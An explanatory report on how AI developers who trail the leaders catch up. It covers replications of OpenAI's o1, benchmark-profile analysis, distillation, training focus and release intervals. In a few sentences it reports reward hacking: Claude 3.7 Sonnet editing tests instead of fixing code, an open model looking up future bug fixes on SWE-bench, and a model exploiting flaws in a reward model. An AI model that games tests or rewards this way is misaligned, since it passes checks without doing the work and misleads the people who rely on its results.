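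*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao et al., 2025), which Moonshot published on 22 January 2025, also describes using RL without tree search or process reward models. It reports a score of 77.5% on the AIME, compared with the 74.4% that OpenAI had published for o1. Two companies succeeded with similar recipes in the same month, which suggests that the problem was easier than it had looked. After R1 came out, Hoogland concluded that o1's method might be guess and check after all. The replications show that a simple method is enough, but they don't show that OpenAI used one, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

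### Wrong turns

DeepSeek tried and abandoned two of the more complicated ideas. With process reward models, Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, and retraining the reward model took more compute.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind AlphaGo, which explores many continuations and uses a second model to estimate which are promising. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a chess player can move, so DeepSeek capped the number of continuations, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model was also difficult to train. Guo and colleagues add that their failures don't show that either approach can't work.

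These are the approaches Rush and Lambert had thought likely. DeepSeek does not say whether o1 prompted it to try them, and both ideas were public before o1. Still, they resemble the wrong hint in the example above. Despite several failed experiments, DeepSeek published a successful model four months after o1 was announced, so the failures cannot have delayed it much.

DeepSeek also failed when it started with small models. Its early RL runs used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not get meaningfully better at the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explained part of the reason in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. If every guess in a group is wrong, every guess gets the same reward, and the model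 has nothing to learn from. RL of this kind needs a base model that already gets the answer right occasionally. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how good the base model had to be, and a follower without a good enough one could have failed even if it knew the whole training recipe.

Critics have accused DeepSeek of distilling R1 from OpenAI's models. If they are right, DeepSeek learned from o1's outputs as well as from its example. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it did not include them deliberately. To test whether RL works without such help, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 was public. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This is decent evidence that the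 method does not depend on leaked reasoning traces, but it does not show how much of R1's far higher score came from the OpenAI answers in V3-Base's training data.

### Did followers lack information or motivation?

Interconnects traces the rumours about o1 to November 2023, when a leak from OpenAI described a model called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources. More rumours followed under the name Strawberry. If Q* was an early form of the same work, rivals had ten months of warning before o1's release and seem to have made little use of it.

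The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt heard from a source he considered credible that OpenAI's staff believed other leading companies had already worked out something similar, when those companies were in fact substantially behind. By his account, OpenAI had held the improvements for some time, and releasing o1 helped its rivals much more than the company had expected.

A reader asked Greenblatt what rivals could have learned from the release that they had not learned from the rumours, and suggested Hoogland's few leaked bits as a possible answer. Greenblatt agreed that those bits had helped a lot, but thought rivals got many of them by using the model, not necessarily from OpenAI's blog post. He also thought companies weren't very motivated to copy the work until they saw how good the results were.

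Greenblatt's point about motivation is the "four-minute mile" effect again. Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes in 1954, and several others did it within the next two years, although he had not shown them a new way of running. In the earlier example, the effect is large if rivals were at 30% before the release and small if they were at 90%.

DeepSeek's history somewhat supports the motivational account. Its researchers had published GRPO before o1 appeared, so they already had the algorithm, and checking mathematical answers automatically was not a new idea either. But they may have lacked a reason to run RL for thousands of steps on a very large model. OpenAI's graph of accuracy against training compute gave anyone with disappointing early results a reason to think more training might still help. The rumours contained nothing so specific, and a sceptical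 manager could easily have dismissed them.

The followers may also have needed less time than their release dates suggest. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and according to Epoch AI, it had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, built on an older base model. So DeepSeek had a working reasoning model within about three months of o1's announcement. Epoch AI also repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks. If that is true, Anthropic probably already had most of what it needed.

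Companies with similar ideas and competitive pressures might have built reasoning models at about the same time anyway. The main evidence against this is Greenblatt's report that rivals were well behind, but it comes from one anonymous source, and the story about Anthropic is also hearsay. Rivals could have had similar ideas and still been well behind if they had the pieces but had given little priority to combining them. Motivation seems to me to explain more of the followers' speed than technical hints do, because they succeeded quickly even though several of the best-informed guesses about the technique were wrong.

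### A second case: AlphaFold 2

The replication of AlphaFold 2 fits the same pattern, although the academics who built RoseTTAFold had better hints. They knew that AlphaFold 2 worked from sets of related protein sequences, used attention (a mechanism for relating distant parts of an input) and predicted the structure in one continuous system, but they didn't know its loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors in training). They could not have copied from Google DeepMind's full paper, because it came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as the paper on RoseTTAFold.

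The academics' final training run for RoseTTAFold was modest, taking four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 still made better use of its compute overall, and the details the academics did not know probably account for much of RoseTTAFold's lower accuracy.

### How much does this help a follower catch up?

The secret method behind o1 was valuable. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a few mathematics and science benchmarks. The estimate is rough, and it includes the benefits of both the training and spending longer on each answer. Data from Anthropic's models suggest that the two contribute about equally.

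By coincidence, ten-fold is also about the size of the compute gap between some followers and the leaders. Copying o1 could not close that gap, because the leaders had reasoning models too, but it kept followers from falling much further behind. A follower that failed to copy it would have been at an effective disadvantage of perhaps a hundred-fold on those benchmarks.

Epoch AI also points out that spillovers, the benefits one company gets from another's research, run in both directions. Leaders read the academic literature and can study open-weight models, and DeepSeek's paper gave them a working recipe and a list of failed experiments for free. Researchers also leave smaller laboratories for the leaders, and vice versa. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. The measure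 is not directly comparable, but an effect of that size would hardly make up for having a tenth of the compute.

DeepSeek's failed attempts support Epoch AI's point that followers still have to run their own experiments. The months a training run takes were less of an obstacle here, because o1's advance was in post-training. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute OpenAI's models had already needed. DeepSeek could apply the method to a base model it had already trained, and it released R1 only a month after V3.

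Few secrets are likely to take so little compute to use. If a leader's next advance comes from a pre-training run ten times as large, its release will again show followers that the goal is reachable and may persuade their investors to fund an attempt, but followers will still need enough chips for a run of that size.

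## What does a benchmark profile reveal about a leader's training?

A model's benchmark profile is the pattern of its scores across many tests, which shows where it is stronger or weaker than its overall level predicts. The uneven scores of OpenAI's o1 gave a clue about the company's method, and followers can look for similar clues in any release. If a leader's new model has improved much more at one kind of task than at the rest, the leader probably trained it harder on that kind of task, and a follower may decide to do the same.

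### From scores to a profile

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic calculation, which uses the same approach as the ECI. It first estimates each model's overall capability from all its scores, then puts that estimate into the logistic formula given earlier, along with a benchmark's difficulty and slope, to predict the model's score on that benchmark. The actual score minus the predicted score is the residual, and a model's residuals on all its benchmarks make up its profile. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at each ECI level, so a follower only needs to look up the prediction and subtract it from the actual score.

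A single benchmark profile reflects both a developer's long-standing training practices and its recent changes. Comparing two successive releases helps to separate them, since a strength that appears only in the second model probably comes from a recent change.

In an example with invented numbers, a follower estimates from a wide range of other benchmarks that a leader's previous model has an overall capability of 150 and its new one has 157. Those seven points are half a year of progress at the frontier's usual rate. All four benchmarks below have a slope of 0.1.

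| Invented benchmark | Difficulty | Old model: predicted / actual | New model: predicted / actual | Predicted gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 154 | 40% / 41% | 57% / 75% | 17 | 34 |
| Web browsing | 150 | 50% / 48% | 67% / 80% | 17 | 32 |
| Mathematics | 160 | 27% / 28% | 43% / 43% | 16 | 15 |
| Science questions | 142 | 69% / 70% | 82% / 81% | 13 | 11 |

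The new model's gains in mathematics and science are about what the formula predicts. Its gains on terminal and web tasks are about twice as large as predicted.

Score gains shrink near the top of the scale, so the follower can compare benchmarks more fairly by using the formula in reverse to convert each score to a capability level. A score of 75% on the terminal tasks corresponds to a capability of 165, eight points above the new model's overall level.

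Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* applies the same idea to whole subjects. It holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI requires a minimum of only two benchmarks in the domain.

A follower could reasonably conclude from the invented table that the leader had concentrated on tasks in which a model acts through tools. Two separate benchmarks show the extra gain, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain it. But the table does not show how the leader achieved the gain. The leader could have used more RL environments or better example answers for SFT, or just tested the new model with a longer time limit.

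A residual of zero in mathematics means that the leader's model matches the prediction, which reflects what other developers' models achieve. Those developers train hard on mathematics too, so typical results may have taken a great deal of work, and the follower cannot conclude that the leader neglected the subject. Because a profile compares developers with one another, it can also miss a change that every leader makes at once. Epoch AI warns that its domain scores are all constructed to rise at the pace of the general index, so they cannot show whether AI as a whole is improving faster at software than at mathematics.

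The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the overall estimate. If the follower had only these four and averaged the capabilities that match their scores, it would estimate the new model's capability at about 161 instead of 157. The mathematics score, which matches a capability of 157, would then look almost four points too low. The follower might report a new weakness in mathematics when the model had only improved elsewhere.

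### Do profiles carry any information?

Models tend to improve on most benchmarks together, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, offers two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at every task, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. A model's benchmark profile would be mostly noise in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would roughly show which abilities the developer had invested in.

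Epoch AI looked for evidence using principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

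The second component was much smaller. It had positive weights on agentic tests, such as OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. When the analyst showed the weights to a colleague, the colleague replied, "it's Claude". Anthropic made the five models that ranked highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that ranked lowest, including GPT-5.

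This fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic programming. The statistical evidence is not strong, because the second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. Epoch AI considers the result only slight evidence for the contingent world.

Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern in individual residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal test on which Google's Gemini models did better. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for multimodal tasks.

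In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* updated the comparison. Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations, but the gap in mathematics seemed to be closing, with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scoring within one point of their general ECI. A follower should be cautious about taking this as a sign that Anthropic had begun to invest more in mathematics, because the general ECI includes the software benchmarks. As in the invented example, part of Claude's apparent weakness in mathematics may just reflect its strength in software, which raises its general ECI.

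All of these analyses come from Epoch AI and use overlapping data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses its own table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The researchers hid some of the known scores, predicted them from the rest, and found that using two factors gave the best predictions. The first was again general capability. Four of the five models at the top of the second factor were Claude models, and competition mathematics was at the opposite end, which agrees with Epoch AI. But agentic web search was also at the opposite end, which doesn't fit the description of Claude as generally agentic. Public sources supplied only 23% of the scores in the table, so the method had to fill in the rest before the researchers could interpret the factors. The evidence that Claude is distinct seems stronger than the evidence for any particular description of how it differs.

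Other studies disagree about the number of factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis of 29 models that found three, and another of 591 models in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to selections of tests and test-takers that are too narrow or poorly suited to this kind of analysis. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but noted that a wide range of release dates raises such figures, because a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test. A follower mostly compares models released a few months apart, so profiles should explain more of the differences it sees than these studies suggest.

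Epoch AI also proposed testing the deep world by finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) did something similar in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapting three psychological tests, including a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Models' results correlated with their scores on standard benchmarks, though the tests also measured something distinct. This is only modest evidence for the deep world, because the study covered just ten models and the original psychological tests are famous enough to appear in training data. Models probably fall somewhere between the two worlds, with enough separate abilities to make their profiles worth reading.

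Anthropic is also an easy case, because people already knew what it was concentrating on. The evidence would be more convincing if someone predicted a leader's focus from scores alone and the leader later confirmed it.

### Why test preparation is useful to a follower

Researchers who want to rank models fairly treat uneven preparation as a nuisance. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, according to Zhang's (2026) summary of the work. Kendall's τ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, so 0.52 means that two benchmarks agree about which of two models is better roughly three times out of four.

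They then gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. The rankings became much more consistent, and a single factor accounted for almost all the remaining variation. So the profiles seem to have differed mostly because of how well each model was prepared for each kind of task. Although a customer choosing a model would want to remove that effect, a follower wants to measure it, because it is trying to discover how the leader prepared its model.

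Preparing a model for a benchmark can also take little training. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, these versions beat the original model by an average of 27 percentage points. Wang and Heckel trained all the models briefly using RL with one labelled example, then with more RL that rewarded agreement with the model's own most common answer. After this training, the gap almost vanished. One exception was a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, which kept its advantage.

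If this holds for larger models, a follower could match some of a leader's impressive residuals with little effort and without gaining much real ability. But Qwen's mathematics models are an awkward choice for this experiment, because other researchers have improved their scores using RL with random rewards, which suggests that the original models had already seen some of the test questions. Wang and Heckel report a similar pattern for Meta's Llama models, so contamination in Qwen is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

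### What developers choose to report

A developer's choice of benchmarks is another clue to its training, even before anyone calculates a residual. In *Lecture 12* of a course on post-training, Lambert argues that the popular benchmarks of any period reflect its training goals. In 2022 and 2023, for example, they tested basic knowledge and conversational style because developers were building chatbots. The harder tests described earlier became popular as developers turned to reasoning models and then to agents.

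A leader's benchmark profile is now quite directly connected to its training, because training and testing increasingly use the same software. The company Prime Intellect hosts more than 2,500 environments that can be used for either. If a leader's launch table starts to include tests of spreadsheet work, the leader may well have been training in spreadsheet environments for months.

Lambert says developers try to raise their scores on about 50 high-priority tests during development and publish some of those scores. They do not disclose which public benchmarks they trained towards and which they held back as a fair check. Readers therefore can't tell whether a benchmark appears in the table because the developer cares about it or because it likes the score.

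Developers vary widely in which benchmarks they highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 releases during 2025, and 63% of these benchmarks were used by only one developer. This variation makes a developer's choice of benchmarks more revealing, but residuals are harder to calculate because a follower cannot estimate a benchmark's difficulty well from one company's models.

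The benchmarks a developer omits can be just as informative as those it reports, because they may indicate where its model is weak. Moonshot's list of benchmarks for Kimi K3 left out cybersecurity and serious mathematics, and outside tests found the model relatively weak in both.

A benchmark that a developer has stopped reporting is harder to interpret. The new model may have done badly on it, or the benchmark may have become too easy to be interesting. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored above 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks examined. Dropping one of those 13 means little, but dropping a test on which rivals still score 60% is more suspicious. A follower with access to the model can run that test itself.

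Outright false scores seem to be a smaller problem than selective reporting. Epoch AI compared developers' reported results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with results from its own runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and four other models, the two figures differed by less than three percentage points. But GPQA Diamond is only one benchmark, with short answers, and developers have many more choices about how to run agentic tests.

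### What breaks the inference

A model may do well on a benchmark because the questions were in its training data, often by accident. According to Lambert, the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, found questions from well-known benchmarks in several popular training datasets. Researchers can sometimes catch memorisation by changing the numbers in a problem and checking whether the model still solves it. But outsiders cannot inspect a leader's data, and most developers do not report how much their training data overlaps with the tests, according to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), who call for such reporting. A follower that mistook a score raised by leaked questions for a sign of deliberate training could spend heavily on a skill the leader had never worked on.

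Training on close copies of a benchmark can lead a follower to make a different mistake. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish such training from leaking the questions and do not consider it malpractice. A follower that sees the resulting residual can correctly infer that the leader trained on such tasks and still misjudge how far the skill extends. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), a comparison of ten models, Kimi K2 came fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, although both test agentic work with software. Training on copies may not be the cause, but the example shows that a single benchmark can misrepresent ability across a domain.

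Agents sometimes cheat, too. In 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench tasks, one open model searched the project's history for the future fix to the bug it was supposed to correct.

Differences in tools can look very much like differences in training focus. An agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and manages what it can see. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, using both a shared harness and the harness made by each model's developer. When they applied principal component analysis (PCA) to all the results, the second component separated the developers' harnesses from the shared one with no overlap. An analyst who had only the scores might have mistaken that component for a difference in training.

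Shi and colleagues also found that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness, with a range of about 45 percentage points across models and nine across harnesses. But their models included very small, cheap ones. Two successive releases from one leader score much closer together, so nine points could be a large share of the difference between them.

Running both releases in the same harness would remove some of this error but introduce another. Leaders train their models in their own harnesses, and Lambert warns that a model tested in an unfamiliar one will look weaker than it is. Time limits also affect scores: allowing three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2 raised GPT-5.2's score by six to 15 points. In the invented example, the new model beat its predicted gain on terminal tasks by 17 points, and a more generous time limit could account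 for most of that.

Small residuals are usually noise. By Lambert's figures, rerunning a test typically moves a score by 0.25 to 1.5 points, and possibly more on agentic tests. Prediction errors are larger. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores, half of their predictions were off by more than 4.6 points, even with two factors. Comparing two releases combines two such errors. If the errors were independent, the typical error would be about 6.5 points, although a developer's lasting habits should make them partly cancel. An unexplained gain of five points is therefore not worth acting on, but gains of 15 or 17 points deserve a closer look.

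Faulty tasks also make scores on hard benchmarks difficult to interpret. Human reviewers working with Shi and colleagues rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. In one, the checking program required specific text that the instructions didn't mention, so a correct solution could fail. A model that seems weak on a benchmark with faulty tasks may have little real room to improve.

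### Distillation or a choice of priorities?

Analysts also use profiles to judge whether followers have copied the leaders, but this is difficult, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Chinese models appear to come closer to American ones on science and programming benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern if scientific and technical skills are easier to extract from a leader's outputs. Chinese developers could also produce it by spending limited resources on the most economically useful skills. CNAS concludes that outsiders lack the information to distinguish the two explanations.

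This is an identification problem, meaning that different causes predict the same observation. Suppose a follower relying on distillation and one working independently on useful skills would each have a 70% chance of showing this pattern. Then seeing the pattern should not change anyone's opinion about which kind of follower it is. Measuring the gap more precisely would not help. CNAS's caution is more credible because the rest of its report argues that distillation is a serious threat and calls for action against it.

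Preparation for public tests is a third possible cause. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro came closer to Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified than on a private programming test. Such preparation may explain some of the pattern that CNAS describes, whether or not the developers also used distillation.

Training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, under otherwise identical conditions, would settle the question directly. But outsiders have neither the original model nor either set of training data, and CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The answer might also go out of date quickly. Followers can now use a leader's model to grade their own model's work as well as to write examples for it, and the benefit may be quite different for a task of 10,000 tokens than for one of ten million.

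CNAS suggests running smaller controlled experiments, studying more closely what Chinese developers say among themselves, and investigating the intermediaries that sell access to American models. The last two could show how common distillation is, but only the experiments could measure how much it improves a model.

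## What do training focus and release cadence tell a follower?

A follower sees benchmark scores only after the leader has finished training. Job advertisements and purchases of training tasks can reveal the leader's plans months earlier. Once the model is released, its behavior, its documentation and the products the leader builds around it provide more clues.

### Signs of what a leader trains on

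OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, could zoom in on a photograph and run calculations while reasoning. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) infer that OpenAI must have trained o3 on problems hard enough to require tools, because a model that can answer without them may never learn to use them. But a follower can't assume that a developer trained for every skill its model shows. o3 was also good at working out where a photograph was taken, which Patel and Kourabi think OpenAI never explicitly trained it to do. If they are right, a follower that built thousands of photo-location tasks would have been copying a side effect of o3's training.

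A model's bad habits can be just as informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests instead of fixing the program. This is reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to earn a reward without doing the task. A model is most likely to pick up this habit if its training rewarded it for passing tests, so the habit was a fairly strong hint that Anthropic was using RL on code.

Products give more direct evidence. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the improvements companies advertise in spreadsheets or slides to extra RL on those tasks. It reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user. Anyone who tried the product could have guessed that OpenAI had trained it on something like these copies. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million, which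 a well-funded follower could afford.

Followers also read the leaders' documents. Z.AI's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), cites Anthropic's documentation for two features of its model, reasoning between tool calls and keeping earlier reasoning available throughout a long coding session. For one customer-service benchmark, Z.AI adopted corrections that Anthropic published in the Opus 4.5 system card. This is better evidence than most because the follower names its source.

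Job advertisements show what a company intends to do, though its plans may change. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* examines the followers' advertisements. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot wanted someone to coordinate rented cloud capacity with its own computing centres. Advertisements can also show what the leaders intend. Kourabi and Patel noticed that Anthropic was hiring engineers to work directly with customers, and took this as a sign that it would sell custom-trained models.

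A leader's purchases may be the earliest sign of its training focus. By January 2026 more than 35 companies were selling RL environments, and coding environments were most in demand. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquired failed start-ups just to get their private code. By their account, Anthropic worked with more than a dozen vendors. Code was still central to its purchases, computer use was a high priority, and biology was a growing area. OpenAI spent more, through fewer vendors and across more subjects. Much of this is informed belief from analysts who do not name their sources.

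A follower might learn about such purchases by using the same suppliers. Kourabi and Patel think Surge AI sells to Moonshot and Z.AI as well as to American companies, and that RL environments contributed a great deal to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. A vendor that sells to both leaders and followers knows what the leaders are asking for, although many environment companies sell under exclusive contracts.

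### The turn to agentic coding

Anthropic made Claude Code, a program in which Claude reads, edits and runs a customer's code, generally available in May 2025. At the time, OpenAI and Google were competing for the top scores in mathematics and science, and Anthropic was hardly taking part. A follower that watched only those rankings could have missed the most important change of the year. Opus 4.5, which many experts treat as the start of the agentic era, followed in November. The change was easier to see in Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Cloutier and colleagues estimate grew by more than $65 billion between Claude Code's general release and August 2026.

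The followers quickly released their own products. In September 2025 Z.AI launched a coding subscription similar to Claude Code for about a tenth of the price, according to KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases*. Moonshot had introduced Kimi Code, which like Claude Code works in a developer's terminal, by the time it released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

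Their training recipes show the same shift. Z.AI trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, with SFT and then three stages of RL: reasoning, agentic tasks and general conversation. It finished by training the model to match its earlier versions on the skills they had learned, because later stages tend to weaken those skills. For the agentic stage, Z.AI built more than 10,000 environments from real software problems in nine programming languages, and thousands more for command-line tasks.

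*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes RL organised differently, with a joint stage covering knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work, using text and images together. Moonshot had already increased the share of code in pre-training. It also trained the model to divide a job among as many as 100 copies working in parallel, which made some searches up to 4.5 times faster. So Moonshot was following the leaders' general direction without simply copying their products.

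Z.AI's results suggest that the new focus worked. GLM-5 scored 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 41.0% for its predecessor and 59.3% for Opus 4.5. Its score on the 2026 AIME stayed at about 93%, where there was little room to improve. On Z.AI's private test of long chains of coding tasks, GLM-5 rose from 43.0% to 52.3% but remained well behind Opus 4.5, at 61.6%. Z.AI also used Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade websites that the models built by clicking through each one and checking the requirements.

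It is hard to know how much of this shift was imitation. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, already combined agentic work, reasoning and coding, so Z.AI had probably chosen that direction before Claude Code's general release. Customers wanted coding agents, and a company could have noticed that without studying Anthropic.

Still, Chinese developers knew the leaders' products well. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026 and found none using Chinese coding tools. They used Claude Code and its American rivals, although Wang acknowledged there might be some confirmation bias. Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance researcher, also says in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that Claude Code is ubiquitous, but thinks the gap with the American leaders is widening.

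### What release intervals reveal

Cloutier and colleagues found that the average interval between leading releases fell from 213 days in the early scaling era to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agentic era. The 51-day figure seems to count OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases together. If so, each company released a model about every 102 days, and part of the apparent acceleration comes from having two companies releasing leading models.

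Even 102 days leaves little time to build a model from scratch. Pre-training alone may take three months, and the developer must then post-train and test the model. But a developer can continue RL after a release and publish the improved model as an update, as DeepSeek did with R1. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so post-training produced 18 months of progress. Short intervals between releases therefore suggest that a leader is repeatedly post-training one base model.

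But a leader with enough chips can start one pre-training run before finishing another. If each new model takes six months to build and the leader starts one every two months, it will eventually release a model with a new base every two months.

Price and speed help distinguish these possibilities, because bigger models generally cost more and run more slowly. On the same chips, two models post-trained from the same base should cost about the same to run and generate text at about the same speed.

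Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Fable cost $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's product page lists a price of $40 for Fable 5.2, which was released in November. According to Anthropic's launch post, the model also generates output up to 30% faster than its predecessor. The lower price and higher speed are evidence against a much larger base model. They could come from running the same base on better software or chips, or from a new, more efficient base, so the test cannot show whether the base changed.

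Commercial decisions can also mislead an outsider. Patel and Kourabi report that DeepSeek served its models at only about 20 tokens per second in 2025, because handling many customers' requests together saved scarce chips. Someone who inferred the models' size from their speed would have overestimated it. A more recent knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, is not reliable evidence of a new base model either, because OpenAI has updated its cutoffs by training an existing base model on more text.

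A follower can use the distinction to judge whether it can respond within months by post-training its own base model, as DeepSeek did after o1, or will need more chips.

### A lag budget

A follower's response time can be divided into steps. The invented figures below show how many weeks each step might take for a follower trying to match a leader's new skill at agentic coding. They compare a follower that trains everything itself, one that starts from an open-weight base, and one that has both an open-weight base and a distilled starting set (example answers written by a stronger model).

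| Step | Everything from scratch | Open-weight base | Open-weight base and distilled starting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and decide | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gather tasks and build environments | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Experiment | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Pre-train | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-train | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Test and release | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 24 | 19 |

The open-weight base saves 15 weeks in this example, 12 of pre-training and three of experiments on the base model's design. The saving is much smaller if the follower can work in parallel. Suppose it spends three weeks on design experiments and 12 on pre-training while another team gathers tasks and tests post-training methods on an older model. The project then takes 26 weeks, and an open-weight base saves only two. It still saves all the chips that pre-training would have used, which may matter more than the time.

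The distilled set saves another five weeks. Its examples give the follower's model a reasonable starting point for RL, and the stronger model can help write or select tasks. Z.AI chose mathematics and science problems that GLM-4.7 rarely solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. This avoids wasting RL on problems that are too easy or unsolvable.

Example answers do not provide a working environment, though. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. Its developers kept only those that met a set of requirements, which included a usable description and tests that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in 20. Computer-use environments are even harder to build, because the simulated computers must run for hours without crashing or giving the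 model a way to cheat.

A follower that borrows a method still needs to run experiments. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves compute by selecting the most relevant earlier tokens. Z.AI found that if the selection software gave slightly inconsistent results, the model deteriorated after only a few steps of RL, so it switched to a slower but consistent version.

Published recipes can also conflict. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, then leaving the research institute Ai2, points out that Z.AI and Moonshot both vary the randomness of their models' answers during RL. One recommends starting with high randomness and lowering it, and the other recommends the opposite.

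Ai2's OLMo 3 is a check on the budget. It came out about nine months after DeepSeek published R1, even though Ai2 had DeepSeek's paper and used answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models as SFT data. Timbers and Lambert, who both worked on the model, disagreed about the pace. Timbers thought nine months was not bad, but Lambert thought it was slow because the team had added reasoning to its existing recipe, which was easier than rebuilding R1's. Lambert attributed part of the delay to the limits of what Ai2 could organise. An open-weight base model or a distilled dataset does little to ease those limits.

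### How closely followers track releases

A follower can notice a release in far less than two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale to train its own model, concentrating on agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

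Anthropic is an interested party, and it uses the case to argue for export controls. If its account is right, MiniMax already had a system for collecting answers and could use it on a new model without working out how Anthropic had trained that model. The switch shortened the first step and perhaps the second, but MiniMax still had to train and release its own model.

Some followers reportedly also wait for DeepSeek's open releases. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* recounts conversations in early 2026 with people in the Chinese AI industry. One said there was a belief within their company that months of experiments could produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. Others claimed that Kimi K2.5 was built on DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 on V3.2. The newsletter presents these accounts as unverified.

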